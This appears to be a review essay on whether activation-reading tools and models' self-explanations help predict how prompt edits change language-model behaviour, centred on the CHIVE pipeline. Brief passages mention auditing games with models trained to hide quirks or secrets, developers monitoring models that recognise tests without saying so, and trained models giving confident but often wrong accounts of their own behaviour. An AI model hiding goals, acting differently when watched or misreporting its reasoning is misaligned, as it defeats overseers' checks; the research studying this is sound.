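Medical records and short passages make for tidy experiments. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted to test explanations of the odd things that language models do in ordinary use. They built an automated system called CHIVE, which works in four steps:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
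2. Another language model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether any given answer shows that behaviour.
3. An investigating agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, the target model answers 30 more times, and a classifier counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge scores how well the results support the agent's account of the cause.

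In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma got the range wrong by treating "max" as the upper limit. The parameter names evidently misled it, because when the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 answers. Removing the surrounding code made little difference, and 73% of answers were still wrong when a comment explained what the parameters did.

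Each experiment can become a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out everything in between. The false claims aren't easy to spot, because the agent thought each of those edits was worth trying. The labels come from running the target model, so they don't depend on the agent's account of the cause, which may well be wrong.

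The researchers then removed claims whose causes were vague, whose edits changed several things at once, or whose effects they couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, so the method is cheap enough to produce such claims in large numbers.

### Three tools for reading activations

With these claims, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read a model's activations help anyone predict it. The predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, which read Gemma's conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also call one of three tools up to five times:

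- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, such as "What is the model thinking about here?"
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that Ayonrinde and colleagues scored in bits, lists the active features, each with a short label.

The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors. Each score below is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

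| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. Karvonen and colleagues looked for a setting that worked by varying the number of calls and the number of positions each call could read, and by having another model, Claude Fable 5, work on the instructions overnight. They also tried a different target model and one that reasons before answering, but the tools didn't help in any of these settings.

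The tools did change the predictors' answers. With Opus 4.8 as the predictor, each tool reversed the verdict on roughly one claim in ten, but it corrected about as many verdicts as it made wrong. The natural-language autoencoder mostly shifted the predictions towards no effect, which raised accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% and lowered it on true claims from 73% to 63%.

The main problem seems to be that the claims are about cause and effect, but the tools mostly describe what is present. Their outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. The descriptions that the predictor requested included the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints were more common and appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the predictor's own judgement improved its score by only 0.001,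 presumably because it already had them in the conversation.

In one case, accurate-sounding descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions at that point mentioned many famous streamers, so the predictor attributed the choice to xqc's fame and predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter. Changing it actually stopped Gemma from looking up xqc. Without the autoencoder's descriptions, the predictor had slightly favoured the right answer.

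Omissions from a description can also help the predictor. In one case, Gemma recommended a program that can't generate text for use as a chatbot, and the predictor had to judge whether reminding Gemma that the chatbot must reply in natural language would change the recommendation. The predictor reached no conclusion until it noted that none of the descriptions distinguished programs that can generate text from those that can't. It then correctly predicted that the reminder would have no effect.

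The same kinds of tools have done well in "auditing games", in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and see whether an investigator can find it. Such quirks tend to show up in the activations as something the prompt doesn't contain. If a model is keeping a word secret, for instance, an investigator can look for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. In ordinary use, however, the cause of a model's behavior is usually in the prompt, and the difficulty is knowing which part matters.

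Activations alone may not contain this information, in which case a tool would have to examine the weights, or current tools may be failing to extract it. Karvonen and colleagues can't tell which. Their result doesn't cover methods that change activations to see what happens, which they excluded because that comes close to running the experiment itself. Nobody knows how high a perfect tool would score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

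Supporters of these tools often say they are better at suggesting causes than at confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, which named the same cause within their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

### Training a model to predict itself

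The claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 about its own. Each model was given one of its own conversations and answered yes or no to whether an edit would have changed what it did. On new claims, both models scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8.

Most earlier training of this kind used planted hints. Researchers add a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)" to a question, then remove it to see whether it had changed the model's answer. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Peter Hase and Christopher Potts (2026) trained a model to acknowledge such hints in its written reasoning when they affected its answer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints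 but only 2 on more general benchmark questions. A model can do well with planted hints just by learning to watch for them, so success with hints may be weak evidence about its explanations in general.

Karvonen and colleagues instead trained models on varied claims and tested them on hints they had not been trained on. In one test, a user described a dispute and gave an opinion on who was to blame. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the user's opinion would change its verdict. After training, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it was false. The larger model never gave that answer before training, and afterwards gave it in only 11% of the cases where it was true.

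When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on identical claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and the same held with the roles reversed. An outsider can therefore learn what looks like self-knowledge here, and the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found may disappear once the outsider has enough examples of the target's behaviour. But the question isn't settled, because an earlier study by Li and colleagues did find an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models and planted hints.

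A yes-or-no prediction is useful only to someone who has already thought of the edit, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write full reports on why they had behaved as they did, including the edits that would prove it. They gave these reports to five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference to any predictor. The trained models' reports helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse. The reports were specific and confident but often wrong, and relying on them could do more harm to a strong predictor because it could already work out a good deal from the conversation.

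### Why the results disagree

Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations from every model they tested helped, while Karvonen and colleagues found that untrained models' explanations didn't help. The tasks were very different. The records used by Mayne and colleagues have a handful of features, and an explanation that names the important ones applies directly to a second record that differs in one or two. The normalised gain fell as the records became less alike. It also depended on the subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a gain of −30.4%. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, CHIVE selects behaviour because it is unexpected, and a model misled by the name of a parameter may be unable to identify the name as the cause.

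The predictors also started with different information. Mayne and colleagues showed theirs a single decision, and Hong and Roth may not have shown theirs the passage. CHIVE's predictor gets the whole conversation, along with a claim that specifies which behaviour to consider, how often it occurs and what the edit would change. The claim therefore already points to a possible cause, which is one of the most useful things an explanation can do.

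Stronger predictors gain less. The results of Mayne and colleagues for their five predictors, averaged over the target models, show how much this matters.

| Predictor | Without explanation | With explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

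(The last two made about 20,000 predictions in each condition and the others about 122,000.)

The two strongest predictors gained less even as a share of their possible improvement, so their higher starting points don't fully explain the smaller gains. All five predictors were weaker than Opus 4.8, which might have gained even less. A study that uses a weak predictor can therefore overstate an explanation's value to a capable reader.

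Finally, the studies tested different kinds of explanation, sometimes under the same name. Step-by-step reasoning ranked first in Hong and Roth's comparison, but Mayne and colleagues found it less useful than the explanations that Qwen 3 models wrote for users. Hong and Roth's target models were told to keep each step short and cite the passage, and their reasoning averaged about 33 words. The Qwen 3 models' reasoning was unedited and averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for their explanations. An activation tool only lists concepts, so the predictor has to work out the rule.

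These differences may explain the conflict, but we can't tell how much each one contributes because the studies changed all of them at once. Having Opus 4.8 predict the answers about patients and employees would be a simple way to separate the effect of the predictor's strength from the effect of the task.

### Why not just run the model?

In all these experiments, the researchers found the right answer by running the target model on the new input. Anyone with access to the model could do the same, and would be right more often than any predictor.

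Karvonen and colleagues accept this, and say that doing well on their test has no use in itself. They defend the test as preparation for questions that nobody can settle by running the model. For example, developers already use activation tools to judge whether a model has recognised that it is being tested without saying so in its output, and they have no known answer to check the tool's output against. If a tool can't explain behaviour whose cause researchers can check, they have less reason to trust it on such questions. Success on the test would be weaker evidence about the tool than failure, because the causes that prompt edits can reveal may not resemble the ones that developers most want to know about.

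Running the model also shows only how it behaves on the inputs someone thought to try. Thirty runs are enough to show that renaming "max" and "min" corrects Gemma's mistake, but someone has to suspect the names first. A hospital can run a diagnostic model on today's patient but not on all its future ones, and an explanation that the model relies heavily on age would help doctors choose which cases to try first. To test fairly whether explanations help in this way, a study would compare a predictor given the explanation with one that instead uses the same effort to run the target model a few more times. None of these studies made that comparison.
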